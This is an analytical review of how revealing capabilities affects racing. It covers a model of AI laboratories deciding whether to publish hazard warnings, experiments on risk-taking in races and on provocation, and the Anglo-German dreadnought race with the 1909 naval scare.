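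Someone looking only at the published warnings could miss this. Advanced laboratories send 60% of the warnings whenever b is below 6.6, however large the reward. A government that subsidized warnings and then checked their quality would find more of them, equally sound and from much the same mix of laboratories, even though each had become more likely to speed up a competitor. If competitors have different costs, the advanced share rises with the reward, but by less than it would if the competitors' behaviour stayed the same.

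### When warnings make an accident less likely

In the example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by three percentage points because defenders act on it, but acceleration by the competitor raises that probability by four. Public warnings therefore reduce risk on balance if the competitor accelerates after fewer than 75% of them.

| Reporting arrangement | Chance of acceleration after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
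|---|---|---|
| Public only, no outside reward (b = 0.75) | 11% | −0.020 |
| Public only, safest reward (b = 2.475) | 38% | −0.039 |
| Public only, b = 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| Public only, b = 7 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Public (b = 4) with a narrower confidential channel | 8% | −0.159 |

These changes are small compared with the underlying risk of 3.6%, mainly because only a fifth of projects produce evidence of a hazard and most laboratories with such evidence stay silent. The numbers are illustrative, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

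Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident when the laboratory gets no outside reward for them, even though some warnings speed up the competitor. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, and a lower risk of one is all it gains by warning. It therefore accepts the cost of reporting and the chance of losing its lead only if it expects the defenders' work to outweigh the danger from a faster competitor.

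This reasoning fails if a laboratory receives an outside reward for issuing a warning, because it may then publish one that increases the risk. The reward could be a subsidy, legal protection or publicity, so the guarantee does not cover a company that issues warnings partly to impress customers or investors. The guarantee also fails if the warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while the competitor's haste endangers other people.

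A modest reward for issuing warnings can make everyone safer. Without one, a laboratory may issue too few warnings because it ignores the harm that an accident would do to others. In the example, a reward of 1.725 reduces risk the most. It raises the laboratory's total return to 2.475 and almost doubles the reduction in risk compared with no reward. Once the total return passes 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good. If the laboratory already has enough to lose from an accident, any reward increases the risk.

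When the return is very low, with b no more than 1 as in the example without a reward, no laboratory may ever issue a warning, because each expects its competitor to take any warning as a sign of an advanced project. Ding argues that this silence is fragile. A less advanced laboratory has less to lose from a faster competitor, so it is more willing to risk a warning. A competitor that understood this would attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced laboratory and keep to its schedule. Real competitors may not reason this carefully.

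### Public and confidential warnings

A laboratory could instead report the hazard to defenders privately. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report lowers the risk of an accident by two percentage points instead of three. The laboratory's return falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced laboratory will accept that lower return if it expects to lose more than 0.25 from the competitor's reaction to a public warning.

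If the competitor accelerated often after public warnings, all the advanced laboratories would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from the other laboratories, so accelerating after one would be pointless. The competitor therefore has to accelerate just often enough to leave advanced laboratories indifferent between the two channels. Because acceleration lowers their payoff by 3, this happens after 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, and 60% of public warnings come from advanced laboratories.

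When public warnings are combined with the narrow confidential channel, both kinds of laboratory report more often, at rates of 31% and 33%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. The reduction is also larger than with the narrow channel alone, which would cut the risk by 0.125 points on the same figures. A confidential channel that reached every defender would cut it the most, by 0.2 points.

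These benefits depend on secrecy. When both channels are available, only advanced laboratories use the narrower one, so a competitor that discovered its use would know the laboratory was advanced and have good reason to accelerate. The channel must also protect almost as many people as a public warning does. If using it lowered the laboratory's return by more than about 1.8, no laboratory would choose it.

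The competitor is restrained because laboratories choose which warnings to publish, and compulsory publication would remove that choice. Every laboratory with proof of a hazard would have to publish it, and because 70% of these laboratories would be advanced, the competitor would speed up after every warning. Defenders would receive every warning, but in the example the risk of an accident would still rise by 0.2 percentage points.

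### Why news of a lead can slow a rival or spur it on

Patent models often show that news of a lead makes a rival slow down, while in Ding's model it makes the rival speed up. Ding attributes the difference to whether the rival can still catch up. If it could not, it would gain less from accelerating against an advanced laboratory than against an ordinary one. A hint of progress would then discourage the rival, so advanced laboratories would have a reason to speak.

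However, a rival can be discouraged even when it could still win. In Kocourek's race, a firm that is one breakthrough behind cuts its effort by 29%. The more important difference between the models is in what extra effort can achieve. In Kocourek's, a breakthrough only brings the lagging firm level, and it must then make another before the other firm does. Ding's competitor has a chance to win a market or a contract by moving early, and Ding assumes that this chance is worth more when the other laboratory is ahead. This is plausible if the leader is about to sign up customers who would be hard to win back, but less so if the competitor would need several further advances before it had anything to sell.

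### How much depends on the assumptions

In Ding's model, the competitor knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent, and it discounts public warnings accordingly. A less careful competitor might notice only that 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced, and accelerate after every warning. If the laboratory foresaw this, it would warn less often, and with a return of 4, warnings would increase the risk of an accident by 0.027 percentage points instead of reducing it by 0.024. The result would be the same if the competitor calculated correctly but thought that a confirmed hazard did not make its own haste more dangerous.

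The competitor also decides only once. It cannot slow down again if it finds that the laboratory was not advanced, or publish a warning of its own, and neither side has a reputation to protect. The firms in Kocourek's model adjust their effort continuously, but they have no reason to cooperate, since the loser gets nothing and there is no accident to avoid. Real warnings may also include direct evidence of what a system can do, as Anthropic's did, and the competitor then needs to infer less from the laboratory's choice to speak.

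The guarantee for unrewarded warnings holds even if the competitor is careless, but only if the laboratory can predict what the competitor will do. Jervis's cases of governments that misjudged how much they alarmed their rivals suggest that this is hard. In Ding's example without a reward, warnings make an accident less likely if the competitor accelerates after 11% of them, as the laboratory expects. If the competitor instead accelerates after all of them, each warning raises the probability of an accident by one percentage point.

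## Experiments on falling behind and on being provoked

Formal models differ on what a laggard does. Kocourek's lagging firm eases off, while the hostile laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues gambles if it is fairly close behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race each other for small sums of money. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished.

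### A race between two players

Each player represented a company and raced against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know when theirs would end. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

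Unsafe development also earned more in each round: 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. But the winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk. One player's setback did not hurt the other, unlike the accidents in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

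Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for gambling to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate task with real-money gambles did not predict how they played the race.

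The group with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but it isn't clear that the lower risk explains the difference. The researchers added this group after recruiting the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

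### What players did when they were behind

When the data did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than confirmed predictions, because a researcher who tries many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rival's example. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) by 1.83. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

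The coefficient for being ahead was −0.296 per step, which multiplies the odds by 0.74. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would therefore choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. But this applies only if both players had just chosen Safe. Combining the coefficients gives a different picture for the other cases:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
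|---|---|
| Both Safe | × 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | × 1.23 |

In the simpler analysis that averages over all four cases, players who were ahead were slightly, but not significantly, more likely to choose Unsafe. The paper's title is therefore too strong. This comparison is hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders at any moment include many people who were reckless from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their figures do not isolate what caused a player's next choice.

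The effects are also fragile. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by only 1.33. That effect and the effect of position both narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

If laggards do take more risks, the reason may be the game's payoffs rather than the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han suggest. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice adds 6.7 percentage points to the winner's risk of losing about 110 points. The expected loss is about 7 points, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in that round. A player sure to win should therefore choose Safe, while one sure to lose should choose Unsafe, because losers keep their earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

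For the same reason, the experiment could not have detected a discouragement effect. In Kocourek's model, a firm that falls behind saves money by working less. In the experiment, the faster option paid more in every round, even to someone with no chance of winning the prize, and nobody could leave the race for something more profitable.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. Some always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. Others start with Safe or with Unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. When earnings strongly influence imitation, always choosing Unsafe does best at the 10% maximum, starting with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying does best at 90%. The simulation matched the real players best when earnings had only a weak influence on imitation and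 behaviour was noisy. It supports the idea that copying can be a good strategy, but it provides no evidence on falling behind because none of the strategies depends on who is ahead.

After every round, both players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. No group raced without this information, which is the experiment's main limit for anyone interested in capability revelation. The experiment shows how people respond to being behind, but not how finding out that they are behind changes their behavior. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second set of pairs in which each player saw only their own progress, like the states in the private-information version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Players who could not see the gap might have relaxed or assumed the worst.

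### When an attack raises resolve

A player who answers one risky move with another may just be trying to keep a chance of winning the prize. In international disputes, people may also respond to a challenge because giving way would be humiliating. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, use the term provocation for a threat or attack that raises the target's resolve instead of lowering it. This is puzzling if people weigh only material losses, because an attack is a sign that resisting will lead to heavy losses.

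In February 2016 the researchers surveyed 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone read about a tense dispute over whether the United States could conduct military operations in the East China Sea. Most then read about a randomly assigned recent incident before saying how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

| Incident in the scenario | Share supporting military force if necessary |
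|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Chinese plane shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% |
| Chinese plane flies dangerously close and almost hits an American plane | 46% |
| Chinese plane flies dangerously close and hits an American plane, whose pilot dies | 58% |
| American plane crashes in a storm and the pilot dies | 43% |

Compared with no incident, the attack also raised the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some American military deaths from 27% to 38%. Respondents who read about the attack expected the dispute to kill more people but still favoured a tougher line. But most of the extra support was for limited force, and only 9% wanted to use force even if it risked war, up from 5%.

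An attack can also reveal what the attacker is able to do, which makes its effect hard to interpret. The attacks of 11 September 2001 outraged Americans, but they also showed that al-Qaeda could kill thousands of people in the United States. If Americans then became more willing to fight, they might have been responding sensibly to this information rather than defending their honour.

Dafoe and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing the collision with the near miss. In both scenarios, the Chinese pilot makes several dangerous passes, and only chance determines whether the planes touch, so both should reveal about the same things about China. Consistent with this, respondents who read about the collision rated China's military strength and its plans for expansion no higher than those who read about the near miss. Yet support for force was 12 percentage points higher after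 the collision. Respondents also became more willing to bear economic costs, while smaller increases in their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war could have been due to chance.

The two scenarios aren't perfectly matched, since a reader might infer from a collision that the pilot had flown more recklessly. The deliberate attack made China's intentions look more aggressive, which may partly explain why it had about twice the effect of the collision. It did not noticeably change what people thought of China's military strength.

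The storm scenario also tested whether any American death in the region might harden attitudes, since people sometimes put more into a cause because they have already lost something for it. A death in a storm had no significant effect on any of the four measures of resolve, so the hostile setting seems to matter.

The researchers asked respondents what had influenced their answers. Those who had read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China than their comparison groups did, and less to avoiding a conflict that could cost lives. Avoiding such a conflict was very important to 67% of those who read about the near miss and 55% of those who read about the collision. There was weaker evidence that they worried about America's reputation. Revenge and a sense of duty to the dead pilot seem to explain more of the effect than calculations about deterring future challenges.

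### Learning about strength without an attack

These scenarios test threats and force, whereas revealing a new battleship or AI model usually harms nobody. But the survey also tested something closer to simply revealing a capability. Dafoe and colleagues told a random half of the respondents that experts considered the American military inferior to China's for a conflict in the East China Sea, and told the other half that experts considered it superior. Which assessment respondents received had no significant effect on any measure of resolve. The estimated effects of the attack were about six to ten times as large.

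This is useful evidence that a rival's strength, stated as a plain fact, doesn't provoke people the way a killing does. It is weaker evidence about arms races, because the survey asked how far the United States should go in an existing dispute, not whether it should build more ships or planes. Someone who reads that China is stronger might want to avoid a fight this year and spend heavily to win one later. Respondents also read the comparison as a single sentence of background, which is very different from first hearing that a rival has put a satellite into orbit. Power may matter in other ways too. In an experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), people were less inclined to believe a promise of restraint from a stronger China.

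Information about military strength can also make people more cautious. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang ran survey experiments in June 2022 and June 2023 for *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*. They found that Russia's invasion was associated with a modest rise in Chinese support for using force, including against Taiwan, and that information about Western military aid to Ukraine curbed this effect. The aid did not threaten anyone in China, but it showed the resistance an invader might face. It also showed that Western governments were willing to act, so the experiments can't separate the effects of Western strength and resolve.

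### Public anger and what leaders do with it

Most of the American survey's findings concern what people want, and governments do not have to comply. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues studied the pressure on leaders in China in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), using two survey experiments and the reaction to real American naval patrols in the South China Sea. They found that incidents people saw as provocative increased public pressure on the Chinese government to respond. A leader who complains of a foreign provocation and then does not take tough action faces more disapproval, even if the provocation is remembered, exaggerated or hypothetical.

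This gives a government some control over the effect. If it presents a rival's display as an insult, it makes restraint harder for itself, and it can avoid some of that difficulty by saying little. The same should apply to a missile test or a satellite launch, although the patrols physically challenged China's territorial claims and a launch need not.

Leaders can also satisfy an angry public without fighting. Based on a survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan, *Can China Back Down?* suggests that Chinese leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. Tough talk may also help if it is vague. In the two Chinese survey experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, citizens disapproved when their government explicitly threatened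 force and then did nothing, but approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy faced a real version of the survey's attack scenario when Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang recount that military commanders pressed him to strike back. He resisted and offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal that ended the crisis. People answering a five-minute survey for a dollar don't have to consider the consequences of a strike as Kennedy did.

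Officials are not necessarily calmer than the public. Leaders usually decide with advisers, and in a large experiment by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and co-authors, groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. If cabinets behave the same way, they may start out more suspicious than the average citizen, and later restraint by the rival will reassure them less.

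Asking officials to imagine the rival's point of view is an unreliable remedy. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. According to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, both publics reasoned as the security dilemma predicts. Taking the other side's perspective could backfire when people felt it threatened their identity or goals.

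Strong states may be especially prone to alarm. *The Damocles Delusion* combines experiments in the United States and China with a survey of Russian elites and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign-policy elites. It finds that feeling that their state is powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling and perceive greater threats. A leading state might therefore react more strongly to a challenger's progress than the size of its lead justifies.

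The survey evidence is a poor guide to how companies behave, because a competitor's product launch rarely involves deaths, territory or national honour. The racing experiment is closer in subject, but its players each decided alone, within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake. A company's managers can take weeks over a decision and may have to persuade investors to pay for it. They can also reduce spending or leave the market, which the players could not. But an accident caused by a company may harm many people outside it, so its managers could have less reason to be careful than players who bore all the losses from their own setbacks.

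## HMS Dreadnought and the Anglo-German naval race

Britain and Germany spent so much on battleships before the First World War that both governments had to look for new taxes, and the rivalry badly damaged relations between them. Germany had planned part of its naval expansion before Portsmouth dockyard laid the keel of HMS Dreadnought. The ship is often blamed for the race because it made every other battleship look outdated and Germany responded by building its own.

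### What Britain showed and what it hid

Earlier battleships carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. Britain's last class before Dreadnought, the Lord Nelsons, had four 12-inch guns and a large battery of smaller ones. The smaller guns fired faster and let gunners correct their aim more quickly. By 1905 new aiming methods seemed likely to make heavy guns accurate at long range, so the designers gave Dreadnought a main armament of only 12-inch guns. Steam turbines, which were new to battleships, gave it a planned speed of 21 knots. A faster ship could choose when to fight and at what distance.

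Portsmouth Dockyard began building HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906, when a large warship normally took two years. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, pushed for this pace. According to Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, he wanted speed partly to deter other countries with a show of shipbuilding power, and he may have hoped to make them hesitate over their own programmes.

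Dreadnought's rapid construction was less impressive than it looked, and Britain could not keep up the pace it had shown foreign navies. William White, a former director of naval construction, pointed out in April 1906 that the dockyard could meet such a timetable only if the Admiralty had ordered many complicated parts under earlier budgets. He therefore thought the official cost of £1.68 million was far too low. The next British battleship of the type, Bellerophon, took 26 months to build, based on the dates in Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*.

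Fisher kept the technical details of Dreadnought secret, along with those of three battle cruisers in the same budget. The battle cruisers had battleship guns but thinner armour and higher speed. White thought the secrecy self-defeating because foreign experts could find out what they needed to know about so large a ship, while the lack of official descriptions encouraged wild guesses.

The idea of an all-big-gun battleship was already public before HMS Dreadnought. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a sketch of an ideal British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American naval officer had argued for one with twelve 11-inch guns. Dreadnought showed in 1906 that the world's strongest navy had committed itself to the idea and made it work.

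The display also limited Fisher's choices. He wanted battle cruisers to replace battleships, which he believed torpedoes and submarines would soon make too vulnerable. Ross sees Dreadnought as an interim ship, meant to prove the turbines and the guns. But the battle cruisers were not ready for trials until 1908, and after promoting Dreadnought so energetically, Fisher could hardly refuse to order more. In January 1906, a committee of his own supporters recommended that all the armoured ships in the next budget be of the Dreadnought type.

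### Fisher's threats

Fisher became First Sea Lord in October 1904. Many Germans, including the Kaiser, feared a surprise British attack on their fleet at Kiel, like the one on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, and Fisher played on that fear. Late in 1904 he apparently told King Edward VII that British ships could go to Kiel and lead the German fleet away, as a policeman leads away a drunk. The only account comes from J. A. Spender, a journalist who had only recently met Fisher and heard the story from him. Because Fisher was so secretive, he probably told Spender the story so that it would spread.

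Some people took Fisher's talk of attacking the German fleet for bluff, but Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote to the prime minister that Fisher meant it. The Admiralty's records, however, contain no study of such an attack. Newspapers whose editors or writers knew Fisher called for the destruction of the German fleet at about the same time, though there is no proof that he prompted them.

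Fisher's intentions are clearer in the summer of 1905, during a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco. He arranged for the Channel Fleet to cruise in the Baltic, where Germany's coast was most exposed, and told the historian Julian Corbett that he had made sure the Kaiser would hear "Our drill ground should be our battle ground." The fleet sailed through the Danish straits in close formation without local pilots. It arrived at Swinemünde in thick fog and anchored between the German fleet and the shore.

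The threats did frighten German leaders. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the British ambassador in December 1904 that the Kaiser and responsible officers had believed an attack was coming. In early 1906, during the conference that settled the Moroccan dispute, the Kaiser ordered his diplomats to accept the French demands in general, saying that neither Germany's artillery nor its navy was fit for war. To that extent, Fisher's policy worked as deterrence.

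British naval strength did not make Germany give up competing, since a country that backs down because its navy is too weak has a good reason to build a stronger one. After a junior naval minister, Arthur Lee, said in February 1905 that the Royal Navy would strike before the enemy had read of a declaration of war, the Kaiser warned the British ambassador that he would probably face demands to enlarge his fleet. He also sought an alliance with Russia to close the Baltic to Britain, and his staffs planned to seize Denmark if war came.

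### What Germany had already planned

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, began expanding the German fleet well before Fisher's appointment. His Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled that to 38. Sondhaus explains that Tirpitz relied on the common belief among naval strategists that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. He expected a fleet of that size to make Britain accept Germany as a world power without a war.

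Tirpitz wanted the Reichstag, the German parliament, to commit permanently to three large ships a year, but under the law of 1900 the rate would fall to two in 1906. He had said as early as 1901 or 1902 that he would bring in a new bill. In February 1905 his office decided to ask for six large cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900, adding one a year to keep the total at three.

He set out the plan in a paper for the chancellor in November 1905. *Obstacles, Success, and Risks* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes his paper as mostly a restatement of existing aims: a guaranteed three large ships a year, a law that would weaken the Reichstag's control over naval funding, and a fleet that would eliminate "the English threat". By 18 November the Federal Council, which represented the German states, had approved estimates that included extra large cruisers, according to the New Zealand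 Herald's *The German Navy* (1905).

Portsmouth had begun work on Dreadnought only the month before. German officials may already have known something about the design, but they had requested the cruisers five years earlier. The 1906 law's rate of three large ships a year is therefore part of the baseline rather than evidence of escalation.

### What changed after Dreadnought

Dreadnought does appear to have affected the size and cost of each German ship. On 6 March 1906 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that future battleships would displace 18,000 tons. The Spectator (1906) reported that he cited Dreadnought as proof that modern ships needed heavier guns, and that he said Germany had to follow.

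Germany had to design new ships before it could do so, which delayed its programme. German yards began their first four dreadnoughts between June and August 1907, although the budget year for two of them had opened in April 1906. The first, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Dreadnought. Fisher gained time only because German designers had to start again, and the delay did not discourage Tirpitz.

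The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark. The Reichstag had to pay for a wider canal as well as bigger battleships. Until the work was finished in June 1914, each new ship made it harder for the German fleet to shift its strength between the two seas. Tirpitz later claimed that the Admiralty had counted on this when it adopted the new type.

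German naval spending rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909, largely because of the change to dreadnoughts. The imperial government could hardly afford this. Its debt was about 3.2 billion marks when Tirpitz wrote his paper, and Seligmann and Epkenhans put it at 4.8 billion by 1910.

The law of 1908 is the hardest step to explain. It raised the rate to four large ships a year by replacing battleships after 20 years instead of 25. The rate was to stay at four for four years and then fall to two for six, giving 28 ships in ten years, two fewer than a steady three a year would have produced. However, Tirpitz intended to make up for the later drop with another law.

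Long before Dreadnought, Tirpitz had wanted Germany to build three large ships every year permanently. A fleet of 60 requires that rate if each ship is replaced after 20 years, but only 2.4 a year if each lasts 25. The Kaiser and the Navy League, a pressure group, had wanted the shorter lifespan since 1905 or 1906, and in the summer of 1907 the centrist and liberal parties competed to support a new bill. Dreadnought made it easier to argue that old ships were useless, but domestic politics and Tirpitz's existing plans already favoured replacing them sooner.

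| German measure | Earlier plans | Effect of the new British ships |
|---|---|---|
| Six extra cruisers, three large ships a year (1906) | Reichstag refused the cruisers in 1900; navy chose to ask again in February 1905 | Little or none on the number of ships |
| Battleships of 18,000 tons (1906) | Tirpitz justified them by pointing to Dreadnought | Strong |
| Wider Kiel Canal (1906) | Germany needed it for the larger ships | Strong |
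| Large cruisers built as battle cruisers (1908) | Earlier laws provided for the cruisers, but not of this type | Strong, through Fisher's battle cruisers |
| Earlier replacement, four large ships a year (1908) | Kaiser and Navy League had pressed for earlier replacement | Partial |

Much of the evidence about motives comes from *England and the German Fleet* (Tirpitz, 1920), an extract from the memoirs Tirpitz published after Germany had lost the war and people were blaming his fleet for it. He wrote that Britain had "forced" dreadnoughts on Germany and every other navy, that the law of 1906 merely renewed an old request, and that the law of 1908 added no ships to the total. Documents from the time support his claim about the 1906 law, but his speech of March 1906 shows that he was already using Dreadnought as a reason for bigger ships.

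His claim about 1908 is true only in a narrow sense. The plan kept the same number of ships, but Germany would now build 20 of them as battle cruisers, much more powerful than the cruisers in the earlier laws. Germany also had a choice, despite the word "forced". It could have kept building cheaper ships and given up its challenge to Britain, and Tirpitz expected relations to suffer when he decided to match the British type.

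Tirpitz also presented himself as a moderate who had resisted pressure for a much larger increase in 1905 and 1906 because it might have led to war. If that is true, Fisher's threats limited the size of the German request. But Tirpitz also said the navy could not have absorbed more ships at the time, and in 1920 he had a strong motive to look restrained.

### Did the new type erase Britain's lead?

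Sondhaus repeats the common charge that Fisher, by making all earlier battleships obsolete, threw away Britain's advantage and let Germany start almost level. The totals below, counted from Sondhaus's own list of building dates, complicate that charge. They include dreadnoughts and battle cruisers but not Blücher, a German ship that fell between the old and new types.

| End of year | Completed, Britain | Completed, Germany | Completed or under construction, Britain | Completed or under construction, Germany |
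|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1908 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1909 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 11 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 16 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| 1912 | 21 | 14 | 34 | 23 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 | 40 | 26 |

Britain never lost its lead in finished ships, and for almost three years Germany had none of the new type. Counting ships under construction, however, the lead shrank from nine against four to ten against nine during 1908, after Britain cut its programme to two ships while Germany raised its to four.

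Older ships also kept some of their value at first. In November 1909 Tirpitz still cited Britain's large stock of older battleships as a reason it could safely accept a naval agreement, although the Daily Mail had insisted that March that only dreadnoughts counted. The charge against Fisher is right to the extent that governments and newspapers began to measure strength in dreadnoughts, which made Britain's big lead look small.

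When only ships of the new type were counted, Germany could now challenge Britain's lead. Tirpitz was aiming for two-thirds of British strength, and from 1909 to 1913 Germany's total of these ships, including those under construction, stayed between about 65% and 74% of Britain's. If both sides had kept adding ships of the old type, he would have needed many years to close the gap.

The historian John Brooks, whose argument Ross summarizes, thinks Britain should have waited to build Dreadnought. The Admiralty's traditional policy was to leave radical innovations to other countries and then outbuild them with its faster yards. Brooks argues that another improved ship of the older type would have kept Britain safe and put off the race. Ross replies that such a ship made little sense once Fisher had ordered battle cruisers that were faster and had more heavy guns, and that it would have taught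 the navy nothing.

Both could be right. Cuniberti's sketch and the American proposal suggest that some navy would have built an all-big-gun battleship before long, so Fisher probably only hastened its arrival. If Britain had waited, though, Germany would have been less likely to redesign its fleet and widen its canal in 1906.

### The scare of 1909

Britain had alarmed Germany by showing what it could do with Dreadnought, but in the winter of 1908 to 1909 Britain was itself alarmed by ships it thought Germany was hiding. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces the panic to reports that German yards had started work on battleships months before the official date of April 1909. London had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912. If the yards were ahead of schedule, the total might be 17 or even 21, while Britain was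 due to have only 18.

The reports frightened the Admiralty because it already had a high opinion of German industry. In 1906 Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the shipyards and concluded that six of them could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship within two years if told to hurry. Guns and turrets took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also kept watch on the Krupp works in Essen, which grew by about five acres a year. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, believed that Germany would soon be able to begin eight or nine battleships a year. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had estimated Britain's own maximum at six.

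This attracted little attention while Germany showed no sign of using its capacity. Then, on 13 October 1908, the newspaper Berliner Tageblatt reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships from the following year's programme. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and wrote that the builders were collecting material. The Schichau yard in Danzig repeatedly refused to let him in.

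The Admiralty then turned to Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers and a former naval officer, who travelled to Germany in late February 1909. The Schichau shipyard turned him away as well, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that workers had launched a small cruiser early and begun a large battleship in its place. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a year. Armour and heavy guns both required nickel.

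The reports were largely accurate. At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that the navy had promised two contracts in the autumn of 1908, months early. He said it had done so to get a better price, and that Schichau might have started early to avoid dismissing workers. He still expected both ships 36 months after the official date.

British officials wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. The two ships, Oldenburg and Goeben, entered service 37 and 39 months after April 1909, and Germany had only ten of the new ships by the spring of 1912. Seligmann suggests that British observers overrated the German yards because they could visit impressive workshops and count cranes, but knew little about the navy's cumbersome procurement rules or the monopoly supplier that kept delivering armour late.

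If White was right about the parts for Dreadnought, the Admiralty had used advance orders to build the ship at record speed. It had also begun another battleship, Collingwood, two months before Parliament approved the money. Fisher might therefore well have assumed that Tirpitz was doing the same on a larger scale.

Concealment made it hard for Germany to correct the error. According to Sondhaus, Tirpitz at first let the rumours spread while he waited to see how many ships Britain would order. On 10 March 1909 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that each country's naval attachés inspect the other's shipyards. Tirpitz refused, apparently to hide the size and quality of his latest designs rather than the number of ships, but the British could not tell which he was hiding. A week later he said truthfully that Germany would have only 13 ships in 1912, but he had previously denied placing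 orders early. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

Parliament had approved two large ships for 1908. For 1909 the cabinet agreed to four at once and four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary. Crowds and newspapers had demanded all eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait," and in July the cabinet decided to build them. New Zealand and Australia each offered to pay for another.

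The fear of secret building caused only part of that increase. In May 1908, before the first rumours, Fisher and Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, had asked for at least four ships and preferably six. Their main opponents in the cabinet, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, would accept up to four. If the cabinet would otherwise have settled on four to six, the scare added two to four British ships, plus perhaps the two from the dominions. New battleships in Italy and Austria-Hungary also influenced the decision in July. But Britain did not compensate by ordering fewer ships later, since the next programme contained five.

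Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as contractors' gossip, and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the danger to get more money. Seligmann makes a good case that the Admiralty was sincere. McKenna had built his reputation by opposing naval spending and risked his career by changing his position. An admiral on the Admiralty board set out the same fears in a private letter to a colleague, and confidential naval handbooks were still repeating the claim of early orders in 1913.

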